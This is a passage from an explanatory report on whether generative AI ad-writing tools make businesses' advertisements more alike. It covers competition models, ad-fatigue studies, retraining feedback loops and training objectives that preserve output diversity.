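Without competition, both producers would always make the type worth 3. With competition, each settles on making it 80 percent of the time, where both types earn the same on average. The better type earns 3 when the other producer makes something else and 1.5 when they match, for an average of 1.8. The lesser type earns 2 when they differ and 1 when they match, which also averages 1.8.

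If both producers instead made the better type 60 percent of the time, each would earn more, but the arrangement wouldn't last. A producer would then earn 2.1 from making the better type and 1.6 from making the lesser type, so each would be tempted to make the better one more often. Doing so lowers the other producer's earnings whenever both make the same type, but a producer looking only at its own earnings ignores that loss.

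Raghavan proves that the same pattern holds generally. Adding producers or raising the penalty for copying never reduces diversity, but competition never produces more diversity than would be best for the group. The best outcome is worth at most twice as much as the one that competition produces.

Competition is less likely to reduce sameness when the tool ranks types of framing badly. If the tool ranks a worthless framing between two good ones, a business that wants the lower-ranked good framing must accept the worthless one at least as often, which makes standing out less worthwhile. Click training could help by moving bad framings to the bottom of the ranking, but it could also do harm by pushing good but unusual framings below mediocre ones.

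### Language models playing Scattergories

To test these predictions, Raghavan had six small language models play 25 rounds of Scattergories, each round with its own letter and category. For each model, he calculated which temperature a player should choose against up to 14 others. Raising the temperature produced rarer answers but also more mistakes, such as "sandal" for a fish. With more players, the temperature they would settle on rose, but it stayed at or below the one that would have been best for the group.

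The best model also changed with the number of players. A player alone did best with Llama 3.1, whose answers were valid 92 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 earned more, and most players chose it. Raising the temperature made both models' answers more varied, but much of Llama's extra variety was wrong answers. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive post-training may be the reason, though he didn't test this.

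A platform could make the same mistake when choosing an advertising model. If it tests one advertisement at a time, it may pick the model with the best first suggestion over one that can produce more good suggestions.

In a second experiment, image generators competed to match the icons of phone apps, so producers could lose by being somewhat similar to each other as well as by being identical. More competitors again led to more variety, and the generator that was best on average did not take the whole market.

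Raghavan concludes that "homogenization due to generative AI is unlikely to persist in competitive markets". This seems too confident for advertising tools, because the players in his tests were programs that knew what every choice would earn. A bookshop owner can't see how many rivals are using the same opening question, and a disappointing click-through rate has many possible causes.

Changing tools is also easier in the game than on a platform. Raghavan tried 33 combinations of prompt and temperature on each model, and a standard clustering program still grouped all the results correctly by model. A bookshop that wanted to sound different would therefore do better to switch to another company's model than to reword its prompt. But Meta's tool is already there when the owner creates the advertisement, and using another one takes extra work.

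Each producer in the game takes a single output, whereas an advertiser can look at several suggestions and edit them. This should reduce the sameness, though Raghavan leaves open whether a small number of choices would do so.

### Why a small trial can mislead

The following example is invented. Suppose all advertisements use one of two framings, A or B. Framing A attracts attention while it is rare but loses its appeal as it spreads. Its click-through rate is 4 percent minus 2 percentage points times s, the share of all advertisements that use it. Framing B always gets 3 percent. The average rate over all advertisements is then:

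s(4 − 2s) + (1 − s)3 = 3 + s − 2s²

| Share using A | A's rate | B's rate | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.000% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.125% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.000% |
| All | 2.0% | – | 2.000% |

The average is highest when a quarter of advertisements use A. If businesses choose freely and can see the current rates, they keep switching to A until it does no better than B, which happens when half of advertisements use A. The average is then back to 3 percent, so their switching has eliminated the whole benefit of having a second framing.

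Suppose that a platform fits a reward model to old records, from when A was rare. The reward model scores framing A at 4 percent and framing B at 3 percent, however often the writing model goes on to use A. Training on those scores pushes the writing model toward using A 100 percent of the time, where the average is 2 percent. A KL penalty might stop the shift earlier, but the average is already below 3 percent once A's share passes half.

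An ordinary trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If 5 percent of advertisers get a tool that always writes A, while everyone else uses B, the click rates will be 3.9 percent for A and 3 percent for B, a gain of 30 percent. Giving the tool to everyone would then lower clicks by a third. A larger trial is more informative but can still mislead. When a quarter of advertisers use A, its click rate is still 17 percent higher than B's, even though any further use of A would lower the average rate.

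The trial would have correctly measured which framing does better at that moment. But the platform needs to know what happens to all advertisements when more of them use A, and it can't learn that by comparing two groups that share one audience.

Meta's trial had this limitation too. About 17,000 advertisers used AdLlama, while roughly 4 million were using Meta's creative tools by the end of that year, so any framing AdLlama tended to produce would still have been fairly rare. Nobody knows how strong crowding is on Facebook, so the 6.7 percent gain in clicks might have persisted with wider use, but the trial can't rule out that some of it came from novelty.

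A platform could test for crowding by, for example, giving the tool to 10 percent of plumbers in some cities and 90 percent in others, then comparing the average click-through rate for all plumbers' advertisements between the two groups of cities. This would work less well for online shops, which advertise to people everywhere.

### Whether people tire of similar advertisements

The invented example assumes that a framing loses clicks as it becomes common. The closest evidence is research on ad fatigue, the fall in response when people see the same advertisement too often. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* gives fatigue as the reason advertisers want varied texts. *A gradual approach for maximising user conversion without compromising experience* (2019) cites studies of banner advertisements in which clicks usually declined after the first exposure and were lower still after the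 third.

Repetition can also help. Advertising researchers widely accept that the response rises at first and then falls as boredom sets in.

In *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (2019), Moriwaki, Fujita and colleagues tested whether similar advertisements, as well as identical ones, contribute to fatigue. They worked with the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent on campaigns to bring lapsed players back to three mobile games. Their fatigue score adds up the advertisements a person saw in the past 24 hours, weighting each by its similarity to the one the system might show next. Someone who has seen that next advertisement three times, and another with a similarity of 0.39 once, has a score of about 3.4.

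For a week, they divided people among three ways of choosing an advertisement, with about 1.1 million impressions each:

| How the system chose | Clicks, relative to random choice | Conversions, relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted clicks | +4% | +4% |
| Highest predicted clicks, allowing for fatigue | +8% | +9% |

Conversions here include people who returned to the game without clicking. Allowing for fatigue clearly increased conversions, but the evidence that it increased clicks is weaker, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1.

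Among people who saw randomly chosen advertisements, clicks fell steadily as fatigue rose, while conversions both rose and fell. Moriwaki and colleagues suggest that people click on a new advertisement out of curiosity but may need to see the message several times before they go back to the game. If so, a model trained on clicks would favor new advertisements more than one trained on conversions. The pattern might also arise because people who see many of a game's advertisements in a day differ from those who see few.

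Meta has measured fatigue on a larger scale. Clayton, who works for the company, reports in *Don't snooze on creative fatigue* that after four exposures, a person's likelihood of buying dropped to roughly 60 percent, presumably of its earlier level. In *Creative Fatigue*, Jon Loomer reports a similar Meta finding, a 45 percent drop after four exposures, but cautions that this average doesn't account for where people saw the advertisements or over what period.

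All of this research concerns repetition by one advertiser. Moriwaki and colleagues kept a separate history for each pair of person and advertiser, so their system would miss repetition across businesses. Suppose ten bookshops each show someone an advertisement once, and any two of the advertisements have a similarity of 0.8. Each bookshop's own record gives a fatigue score of 0. A record covering all ten shops would give a score of 7.2 at the tenth advertisement.

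It is unknown whether people tire of similar ads from different advertisers. Someone tired of one game's ads may be tired of the game itself, while a similar ad from a second bookshop at least offers a different shop. Amazon Ads warns that generic messaging can speed up fatigue, which hints that the effect may extend across advertisers. A platform could add exposures to other advertisers' similar texts to the fatigue score and test whether the new score predicts clicks better than the old one.

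### Why a platform might want variety

A platform has more reason than any one advertiser to care about crowding, because it earns money from all of them. In the invented example, businesses choosing freely give A a 50 percent share, while a platform paid by the click would prefer 25 percent. But the platform has to notice the problem first, and Meta's published advice is about variety within one advertiser's account, not across advertisers.

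Meta's *Creative fatigue*, a guide for software developers, explains how to get a warning when an audience has seen the same advertisement too often. It suggests remedies such as new images or videos, a wider audience and Meta's own creative tools. Another guide, *Opportunity Score and Recommendations*, describes a recommendation that uses generative AI to make new versions of an overexposed advertisement. This may well work for one bookshop. If a hundred bookshops accept the recommendation, people will see fresher advertisements from each shop, but all of them will have been generated by the same system.

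Advice from outside Meta also focuses on variety. In *Meta Ads*, DeFazio (2026) recommends that advertisers vary their opening lines, messages, formats and offers so that Meta has more combinations to match with different audiences. Jon Loomer, who writes about advertising on Meta, explains that varied advertisements now do much of the targeting that advertisers used to do by choosing an audience. He says that Meta wants the texts to differ significantly, and that Meta's AI-generated versions are a quick way to add variety.

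Meta has also invested in handling the extra versions. Its Andromeda system finds candidate advertisements for each viewer, and Meta (2024) said that the design supports exponential growth in the output of its creative tools.

This could make advertisements differ more between businesses as a side effect. If a crime bookshop and a textbook shop each write for their own customers, their advertisements will probably become less alike. But if every bookshop makes one advertisement with a question, one with a discount and one with a story, the accounts will all look the same even though the advertisements within each one vary.

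Another feature might push businesses toward similar themes more directly. According to Swipe Insight's *Meta Introduces New Creative Insights for Ad Accounts to Optimize Campaigns*, Meta lets advertisers compare their themes with those that work for similar businesses, and provides examples. A bookshop that follows this guidance will move toward whatever worked for other bookshops. In the invented example, it would move toward framing A until that framing reached a 50 percent share.

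Platform executives have begun to talk about sameness between advertisers. At the 2026 Cannes Lions advertising festival, Abby Laursen of Snap described "feeds of endless content that tend to look very similar", according to Digiday's *Platforms’ AI dilemma*. Davang Shah of LinkedIn said that language models draw on the same pool of data, so their recommendations could drift toward an average. Moritz Bartsch of TikTok put more of the blame on users, saying that one-line requests will get generic results.

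These remarks show that the companies know about the concern, but they include no measurements, and the speakers had a commercial interest. Laursen, for example, argued that Snapchat's focus on real relationships puts it in a strong position. Executives from several of the companies said that people should supply the ideas while AI speeds up production. This division of work would preserve variety among businesses that have ideas and time, but the plumber with no marketing staff may not be one of them.

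### When writers and models adapt to each other

Unlike competition, which changes what businesses want from a tool, retraining changes the tool itself. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models what happens when writers adapt to a language model and the model learns from what they write.

They describe a writer's style as a set of proportions, such as how often each kind of sentence appears. At each step, a writer moves part of the way toward a target:

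target = (1 − λ) × own preferred style + λ × model's current style

Here λ (lambda) is the pressure to conform. At 0, the writer aims only for their own preferred style, and at 1, they aim to copy the model's. The writer's preferred style never changes.

The model can stay fixed or move toward the average of what everyone writes, or each writer can have a personal version that learns partly from that writer and partly from everyone. The share of new learning that comes from the writer is ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1.

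Suppose the only feature is the share of advertisements that open with a question. A bookshop prefers 60 percent, a plumber prefers 20 percent, the model starts at 80 percent, and λ is 0.5 for both businesses. (These figures are invented.) The equations lead to the following results:

| Model | Bookshop | Plumber | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Shared and fixed | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
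| Shared and retrained on both | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Personal, ρ = 0.5 | 53% | 27% | 27 points |
| Personal, ρ = 1 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Sharing the model halves the difference between the two businesses. Retraining it leaves the remaining difference unchanged but moves the point toward which they converge from the model's original 80 percent to the businesses' own average of 40 percent, so the original model's style has no influence in the long run. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of writers with the same λ, and that the differences shrink to 1 − λ times their original size whether or not the model is retrained. The writers all reach a single style only if their targets coincide, for example because λ is 1.

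Retraining can matter more when some writers conform more than others. Suppose two businesses both prefer 40 percent, but one has a λ of 0.2 and the other 0.8. A fixed model at 80 percent moves them to 48 and 72 percent, creating a difference between them. Retraining brings the model to 40 percent and removes that difference.

In a simulation with 100 writers who conformed to different degrees, retraining the shared model left less variety than keeping it fixed. With personal models, the final diversity score rose from about 0.06 to 0.17 as ρ went from 0 to 1. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the simulation's settings for illustration and did not estimate them from real writers, so the figures are not predictions for any particular platform.

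They also let writers choose how much to conform. Conforming makes a text easier to read and more polished, but it takes the writer away from their own style and makes everyone less distinct. Writers conform too much because each ignores the effect on the others, which is also why Raghavan's producers crowd into the better type. If nobody values being distinct, the convergence does no harm.

In their model, writers who refuse to conform still lose when others do, because there is less variety for them to stand out against. That conclusion probably doesn't apply to advertising, where an unusual advertisement may become more valuable as the rest become alike. In the invented example, a business that keeps using B when everyone else has moved to A gets 3 percent while the others get 2.

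The model also covers style rather than ideas, and it assumes that writers keep a preferred style of their own. λ is close to 0 for an owner who rewrites every suggestion and 1 for a business that publishes whatever the tool produces. Full automation would move more businesses to 1.

### Retraining on the results of a model's own advertisements

Thejaswi and colleagues' model learns from what people write, regardless of how well the writing performs, whereas an advertising platform would retrain on what got clicks. AdLlama's developers trained it only once, on old records, but suggested adding the results of its own advertisements.

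Retraining on new results would correct one of the errors in the crowding example, because a reward model fitted after A had spread would reflect A's lower click rate. If each retraining changed the writing model only slightly, the share of A would settle near 50 percent, as it would under free choice. It would not settle at 25 percent, because the reward still wouldn't count the clicks that each new A advertisement takes from the others. A reward that takes account of other users' texts could count them.

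If each retraining changed the model a lot, the platform could swing between writing mostly A and mostly B. Suppose every new model writes 95 percent of advertisements in whichever framing did better in the latest data. The first model mostly writes A, whose click-through rate falls to 2.1 percent. The second mostly writes B, which makes A rare again and raises A's rate to 3.9 percent, so the third returns to A. A year's advertisements would contain about as much A as B. But in any one month, two businesses would have a 90 percent chance of using the same framing, and the average click-through rate over the year would be only about 2.6 percent.

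The swings depend on having data about both framings. If every advertisement used A, the platform would get no results for B and could stay at 2 percent indefinitely. Moriwaki and colleagues point out this problem in systems that always show the advertisement with the highest predicted clicks. These systems produce poor training data because they never try the alternatives.

Moriwaki and colleagues used Thompson sampling to keep exploring, which means testing options that look worse. The method draws each advertisement's estimated appeal at random from a range that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. An advertisement with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is shown. As results accumulate, the range narrows and the method explores less. That is a drawback when crowding can change which framing is best, because a framing that did worse last year might do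 best now.

A platform can keep exploring with a small share of its impressions. If 95 percent of 100,000 impressions go to A, B still gets 5,000 impressions and about 150 clicks, which is enough to show quite reliably that B's 3 percent click rate beats A's 2.1 percent. With only 100 impressions, B would get about three clicks, and the platform would learn almost nothing.

A platform can use exploration to test only what someone has written, so if it persuades every business to use its tool, it loses a source of information about the tool's mistakes.

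Repeated training can also narrow a model even if the rewards stay the same. The KL penalty keeps the new model close to a reference model, so it matters which reference the developers use. In the earlier bookshop example with five framings, one round of training with β at 0.1 raised the share of questions from 20 to 64 percent. If the developers use that trained model as the reference for the next round, the formula applies the same push again. Two rounds are then equivalent to one with β at 0.05, and five rounds to one with β at 0.02:

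| Rounds of training | Share of questions, original reference kept | Share of questions, latest model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 86% |
| 5 | 64% | 99% |

The penalty is the same in every round of the last column, so the developers might not notice that its total effect has weakened. Crowding would slow the narrowing if questions became less effective as they spread and if the reward model learned from the new results.

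### How far model collapse applies

Model collapse is a more general danger. When developers repeatedly train models on text from earlier models, quality can decline and rare kinds of content can disappear, as Thejaswi and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

Retraining can increase sameness by chance. The texts that the next model learns from may not include a rare framing, just as a platform's training data may not include a small trade. Over many generations, more and more rare framings can disappear this way.

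Chance matters less with as much data as Meta has. Among the 7 million pairs used to train AdLlama's reward model, a framing that occurs once in 1,000 would appear thousands of times. The same framing could still disappear by chance in a small trade, such as beekeeping supplies, which might have only a few hundred ads.

Advertising data also differ from the text in a closed loop, where each model learns only from the one before. Owners choose and edit suggestions, some write without the tool, and clicks add new information about what people respond to. All of these can keep a mistake from passing unchanged into the next model. But if clicks consistently favor a few framings, those framings will make up a growing share of the training data, and the others may become rare even among millions of examples.

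Findings on model collapse are therefore most relevant to a platform that trains its next model to imitate the last one's advertisements. Meta did something similar when it trained its first Text Generation model on rewrites by a larger model. The findings are less relevant to a platform that uses its own advertisements only to learn which texts got more clicks. Such a platform could still run every new model on the same set of requests from real businesses to check whether the output is becoming less varied.

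## Which training objectives preserve variety, and what do they cost?

Several training objectives keep a model's answers varied, and in some experiments quality improved as well. But nearly all of them reward differences among answers to a single prompt. No published study appears to have trained a model to make users' texts differ from one another, so the likely effects of doing so have to be worked out from theory.

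### Rewarding answers that are both good and different

Researchers at Meta have published an objective of this kind, although AdLlama's training didn't use it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, which generates several answers to each prompt and gives each one this reward:

reward = quality × diversity

An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, according to a classifier trained on people's judgments. Suppose a bookshop gets four suggestions, and two of them make the same pitch. Each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. If one of them has a quality of 0.9, its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A customer's story with a quality of 0.7 and no duplicates has a reward of 0.7, so training favors the story.

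The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, on 10,000 prompts from real users. The table shows how often another model preferred its answers to a standard set, and how many distinct answers it gave when asked the same thing repeatedly:

| Training reward | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 53.8% | 3.59 |
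| Quality × difference in meaning (Darling) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers, while Darling kept them all and had a slightly higher win rate. The paper's main comparison shows a larger gain in quality, from 48.7 to 55.2 percent, but the quality-only version in that comparison also used a rescaling step that Darling omits. With that step restored, Darling gave only 3.35 distinct answers, so much of its success depends on a technical choice unrelated to diversity.

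The clearest sign that Darling reduced performance was on a set of hard prompts, where its win rate was 31.1 percent, compared with 33.9 percent for training on quality alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

Multiplying the two scores would cause a problem with AdLlama's reward model, because only the differences between its scores matter. If every score from the model were 1 lower, the product would be −0.07 for the duplicated pitch and −0.3 for the story, so training would favor the pitch. A platform would have to choose a zero point first, or add the two scores instead. Li and colleagues tested addition and got nearly as much variety as with multiplication.

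d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, keep variety by storing it. They use problems with several correct solutions, such as coloring a network so that no two linked points match. The first time the model finds a new solution, the training program saves it, and later training practices all the saved solutions equally. A solution found once therefore gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. Adding this step improved both accuracy and variety across three model sizes.

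Leading models need something like this on such problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 coloring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average.

No program can verify that an advertisement is correct, so a platform would need another rule for choosing which ones to save. For example, it could save one advertisement for each framing that reached a minimum click-through rate. Training equally on the saved advertisements would then push the model toward using those framings equally often, even if some barely reached the minimum.

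### Training with numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MODA, which trains one model to answer the same prompt in six different ways. The training program tells the model "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, without describing the roles. Each answer then earns:

reward = a × quality + b × gate × distance − penalties

The numbers a and b are weights. Distance is (1 − cosine)/2, measured to the most similar of the other five answers. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so a bad answer gets nothing for being different. The researchers set the threshold for each prompt using five answers from the untrained model. The penalties are for excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

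Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original model, Qwen3-8B, named 18. On a broader set of open-ended prompts, the trained model's answers were 77 percent further apart than those of an untrained model given the same roles, so roles alone didn't produce this variety.

A user who wants one good answer can leave out the role. Used that way, the trained model's average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent. The costs appear when the roles are in use. The table gives scores before and after training, and each task has its own quality scale:

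| Task | Quality | Average distance between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.22 → 0.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.14 → 0.55 |
| Ideas for research papers | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| Open-ended questions, with reasoning | 4.90 → 3.39 | 0.26 → 0.80 |
| Scientific hypotheses, with reasoning | 3.93 → 3.71 | 0.16 → 0.88 |
| Ideas for research papers, with reasoning | 3.79 → 3.68 | 0.14 → 0.19 |

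"With reasoning" means the model works through the problem before answering. Quality fell in five of the six cases, usually slightly, but by almost a third for open-ended questions with reasoning.

One of the paper's examples shows how variety can make answers worse. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles gave six different answers, including Michael Connelly's thriller *The Night Fire*, which seems much weaker. For an advertiser, the equivalent would be an ad with a new framing that suits the shop less well.

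### Matching the variety of human writing

Another approach is to train the model to imitate people until its answers vary as much as theirs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han's experiments with surveys, described earlier, use this ratio:

R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means they match each other twice as often as people's do. Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys. Training on a small dataset can reduce variety, however. The fourth model's ratio started close to 1, rose as high as 2.2 early in training on one survey, and then recovered.

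Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

|model's chance of a match − people's chance of a match| ≤ √KL

KL here is the divergence from people's distribution of answers to the model's. The guarantee is weak unless the model imitates people very closely. To be sure that the two chances differ by at most 2 percentage points, a platform would need a divergence of 0.0004 or less.

This objective comes closer than Darling or MODA to addressing variety between users. If two bookshops type the same request and the model gives each a random draw from what human copywriters would have written, the two texts will match about as often as texts by two different copywriters would.

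Alibaba's best click-trained titles got more clicks than human-written ones. A model that imitated people perfectly would lose that gain, because its objective rewards typical human performance. A platform could use the imitator as the reference model for click training, but that training could reduce variety again.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The user, or the platform's software, asks the model for, say, five answers and the probability of each. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with poems, stories and jokes, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. The user or software can also ask for unusual answers, such as only those with a probability below 10 percent.

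Verbalized sampling recovers some of the variety that earlier training seemed to have destroyed. A 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45 percent for diversity on poems. After preference training, it scored 11 percent when the researchers asked for one poem at a time, but about 30 percent with verbalized sampling.

Asking for probabilities may add little beyond asking for a list. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, jokes requested as a plain list 2.93, and jokes requested with probabilities 3.01. The gain from adding probabilities was larger for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93 percent of the possible answers with the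 plain request and 87 percent with probabilities.

The basic version lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions in which the model was prompted to reason first, or to give its answers over several turns, avoided the loss and improved quality in larger models.

Asking for a list adds variety because the model generates each item with the earlier ones in context. But two bookshops send separate requests, so the model can give both the same list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models can often describe the right distribution but can't produce it one answer at a time. A platform could use ordinary software to pick one item from each list at random, according to the probabilities the model states. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead proposes training models so that their answers follow the distributions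 they state.

Changing the prompt takes so little effort that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that developers must change training to preserve variety. They also point out that the study making this claim never showed that changing training would help.

### A test on advertisements

Aoki, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Diversity and Quality in Ad Text Generation*, measured the trade-off between diversity and quality in advertising. They had general-purpose models write five short Japanese ads for each product, and varied how the models selected words. They didn't train the models for diversity, but their results suggest what might be lost by making the wording more varied.

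For one model, they compared sampling only from the likeliest words with sampling from all words at rising temperatures:

| Sampling | Diversity of wording | Predicted clicks, relative to human ads | Match with product information | Within length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest words only | 0.515 | 98.1% | 0.832 | 94.0% |
| All words, temperature 1 | 0.890 | 97.4% | 0.808 | 90.9% |
| All words, temperature 1.5 | 0.967 | 96.7% | 0.773 | 80.9% |
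| All words, temperature 2 | 0.991 | 96.3% | 0.740 | 61.9% |

Diversity nearly doubled while predicted clicks fell by less than 2 percent. The larger drawback was that more than a third of the advertisements exceeded the length limit at the highest temperature, so the platform couldn't use them. The advertisements also matched the product information less closely, which is a concern because a small change in wording can turn "paid" into "free".

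Some methods increased variety with little or no loss of quality. An algorithm that searches for several dissimilar texts achieved a diversity of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary search. It also produced slightly better predicted clicks and slightly more advertisements within the limit. Taking one text from each of five models gave a diversity of 0.93, higher than any single model's, with quality close to the five models' average.

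Aoki and colleagues say that writing all five advertisements in one response improves diversity but worsens quality. Their figures seem to contradict this, because the single response scored higher on all four measures than the same model did with the same settings elsewhere in the paper. The higher scores fit the finding that lists help.

The clicks in this study were predicted separately for each advertisement, so they don't include any benefit from standing out. Aoki and colleagues also measured only wording, because they assumed the product details had to stay the same. A new framing might lose more clicks than a new phrase would, or it might gain some.

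### The same five framings for everyone

Darling, MODA and verbalized sampling can all succeed completely while every business publishes the same kind of advertisement. Suppose five bookshops use a tool that offers each of them a question, a discount, a customer's story, a deadline and a joke. Each shop picks the one with the highest predicted clicks, which is the question. A second tool offers each shop five versions of a single framing, but a different framing for each shop:

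| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Framings in each shop's list | 5 | 1 |
| Darling's diversity score for each suggestion | 1 | 0 |
| Within-user variety of suggestions | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Between-user variety of suggestions | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Framings among the five published advertisements | 1 | 5 |

Under Darling, the first tool would get the highest score and the second would get zero, even though only the second gives the public five framings. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* notes this weakness in existing methods, some of which offer "a uniform type of 'creativity' to every user asking similar questions."

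Researchers have tested something like the second tool on a small scale. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* reports that story plots were fairly similar within each persona and varied more between personas.

MODA could support such a tool if the platform assigned each shop one role instead of showing every shop all six answers. With random assignment, two bookshops would have a one-in-six chance of sharing a role. The training already pushes roles to answer differently when the request is the same, which is when two shops most need different answers. Nobody appears to have tried assigning roles this way.

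### A penalty for resembling other users' texts

A more direct objective compares each new text with a pool of texts that other users have received:

reward = r(x, y) − λ × (average similarity of y to the texts in the pool)

Here r is the usual click score, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. RELATE's penalty for common phrases is the nearest published equivalent in advertising, but it covers only wording and may count several versions of one advertisement. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes "semantic repulsion", which lets users steer a model away from its most typical answers. It works while the model is writing, so it doesn't change the training. The user study had 16 participants. No one seems to have published the penalty above for a shared writing tool, so the following results are a derivation.

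Take the bookshop's five framings again, with click scores from 0.5 for a question down to 0.1 for a joke, and suppose that every business has the same ranking. Count two texts as completely similar if they share a framing and completely different if they don't. A framing's average similarity to the pool is then just its share of the pool. If training continues until no framing in use earns more than another, and there is no KL penalty, the shares are:

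| λ | Question | Discount | Story | Deadline | Joke | Chance that two users match | Average click score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 33% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 41% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% | 0.35 |

With λ at 1, for example, a question earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and a deadline earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A weak penalty has no effect, because even when every advertisement is a question, the question's advantage over the discount is at least as large as the penalty. Beyond that point, the first gains in variety lower the average score least for their size. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a match by 59 percentage points and the average score by 0.06. Raising it from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of a match by only another 7.5 points and the average score by 0.05.

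If the platform's pool includes every trade, a bookshop's text will look unusual just because it mentions books. With only bookshops in the pool, the penalty may discourage the model from mentioning books at all. The similarity measure should compare framing or style and ignore the product. The platform wouldn't need to check every text, since a random sample of 1,000 would usually estimate a framing's share to within about 3 percentage points.

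The pool should include the texts businesses publish as well as the tool's suggestions. With λ at 1, 40 percent of suggestions are questions, but a shop that sees five independent suggestions has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one question. If every shop looks for a question, nearly all of them will publish one. A penalty based on published texts would make questions rarer among the suggestions. This would restore variety, but only by making it harder for shops to get the advertisement they want.

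### Separate rewards for different audiences

A platform could instead train the model to maximize clicks within each audience:

total reward = Σ (share of audience g) × (average of r_g(x, y) for texts written for audience g)

Here r_g is a reward model for audience g. In the earlier example of two audiences, one preferring questions and the other discounts, showing everyone questions gave a click-through rate of 3.2 percent. Showing each group the framing it prefers raises the rate to 4 percent, so variety increases clicks by a quarter. Lu and colleagues' work on advertising images is a published example of giving a model information about different groups.

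*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a training objective for when the platform doesn't know which audience it is writing for. It replaces the single reward with a range of possible rewards and scores a set of answers together. Suppose the score is the click-through rate of whichever text in the set suits the audience best. A set of two questions would score 3.2 percent on average, and a set of one question and one discount offer would score 4 percent. The paper argues that this kind of variety need not reduce the expected reward.

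But separate rewards produce different texts only where audiences differ. Two bookshops with the same kind of customers could still get the same advertisement. Likewise, the writers in Thejaswi and colleagues' model keep only as much variety as their personal targets have.

Separate rewards also need more data. Divided among 1,000 trades, AdLlama's 7 million pairs would average about 7,000 per trade, and a small trade would have far fewer. A reward model for a single shop might have only a handful of pairs, so it would have to rely heavily on other shops' results, which would make its rankings more like the rankings for those shops.

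### Rewarding what a text adds to the pool

A penalty for similarity leaves out part of the harm a duplicate does. When one more bookshop asks a question, its advertisement resembles the others and makes them less distinctive too. Suppose a platform wants to maximize the average click score minus the chance of a match. A penalty weight of λ = 1 gives 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, while λ = 2 gives 0.35 − 0.225 = 0.125. The penalty has to be twice as large as it first seems because similarity affects both texts in a pair. The crowding example has the same gap between what each business would choose and what is best for them all.

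Rewarding each text for its marginal contribution counts both effects. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Darling's, uses this method to train models on mathematics. It first scores the diversity of a whole set of answers:

D = average of −log(1 + m)

Here m is an answer's average similarity to the others. The marginal contribution of an answer is then:

contribution = D(whole set) − D(set without this answer)

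Suppose a set contains two identical questions and one story. Each question has an average similarity of 0.5 to the other two texts, and the story has 0, so D is −0.27. Removing the story leaves two identical questions and lowers D to −0.69, so the story contributes +0.42. Removing one of the questions leaves two completely different texts and raises D to 0, so that question contributes −0.27.

Adding this contribution to the usual training signal raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 47.2 to 52.8 percent. With a stronger training algorithm, accuracy rose less, from 51.7 to 53.8 percent. Variety helps in mathematics because exploring more approaches can uncover a correct one. Variety might also increase clicks if training uncovers a good framing that the model rarely used.

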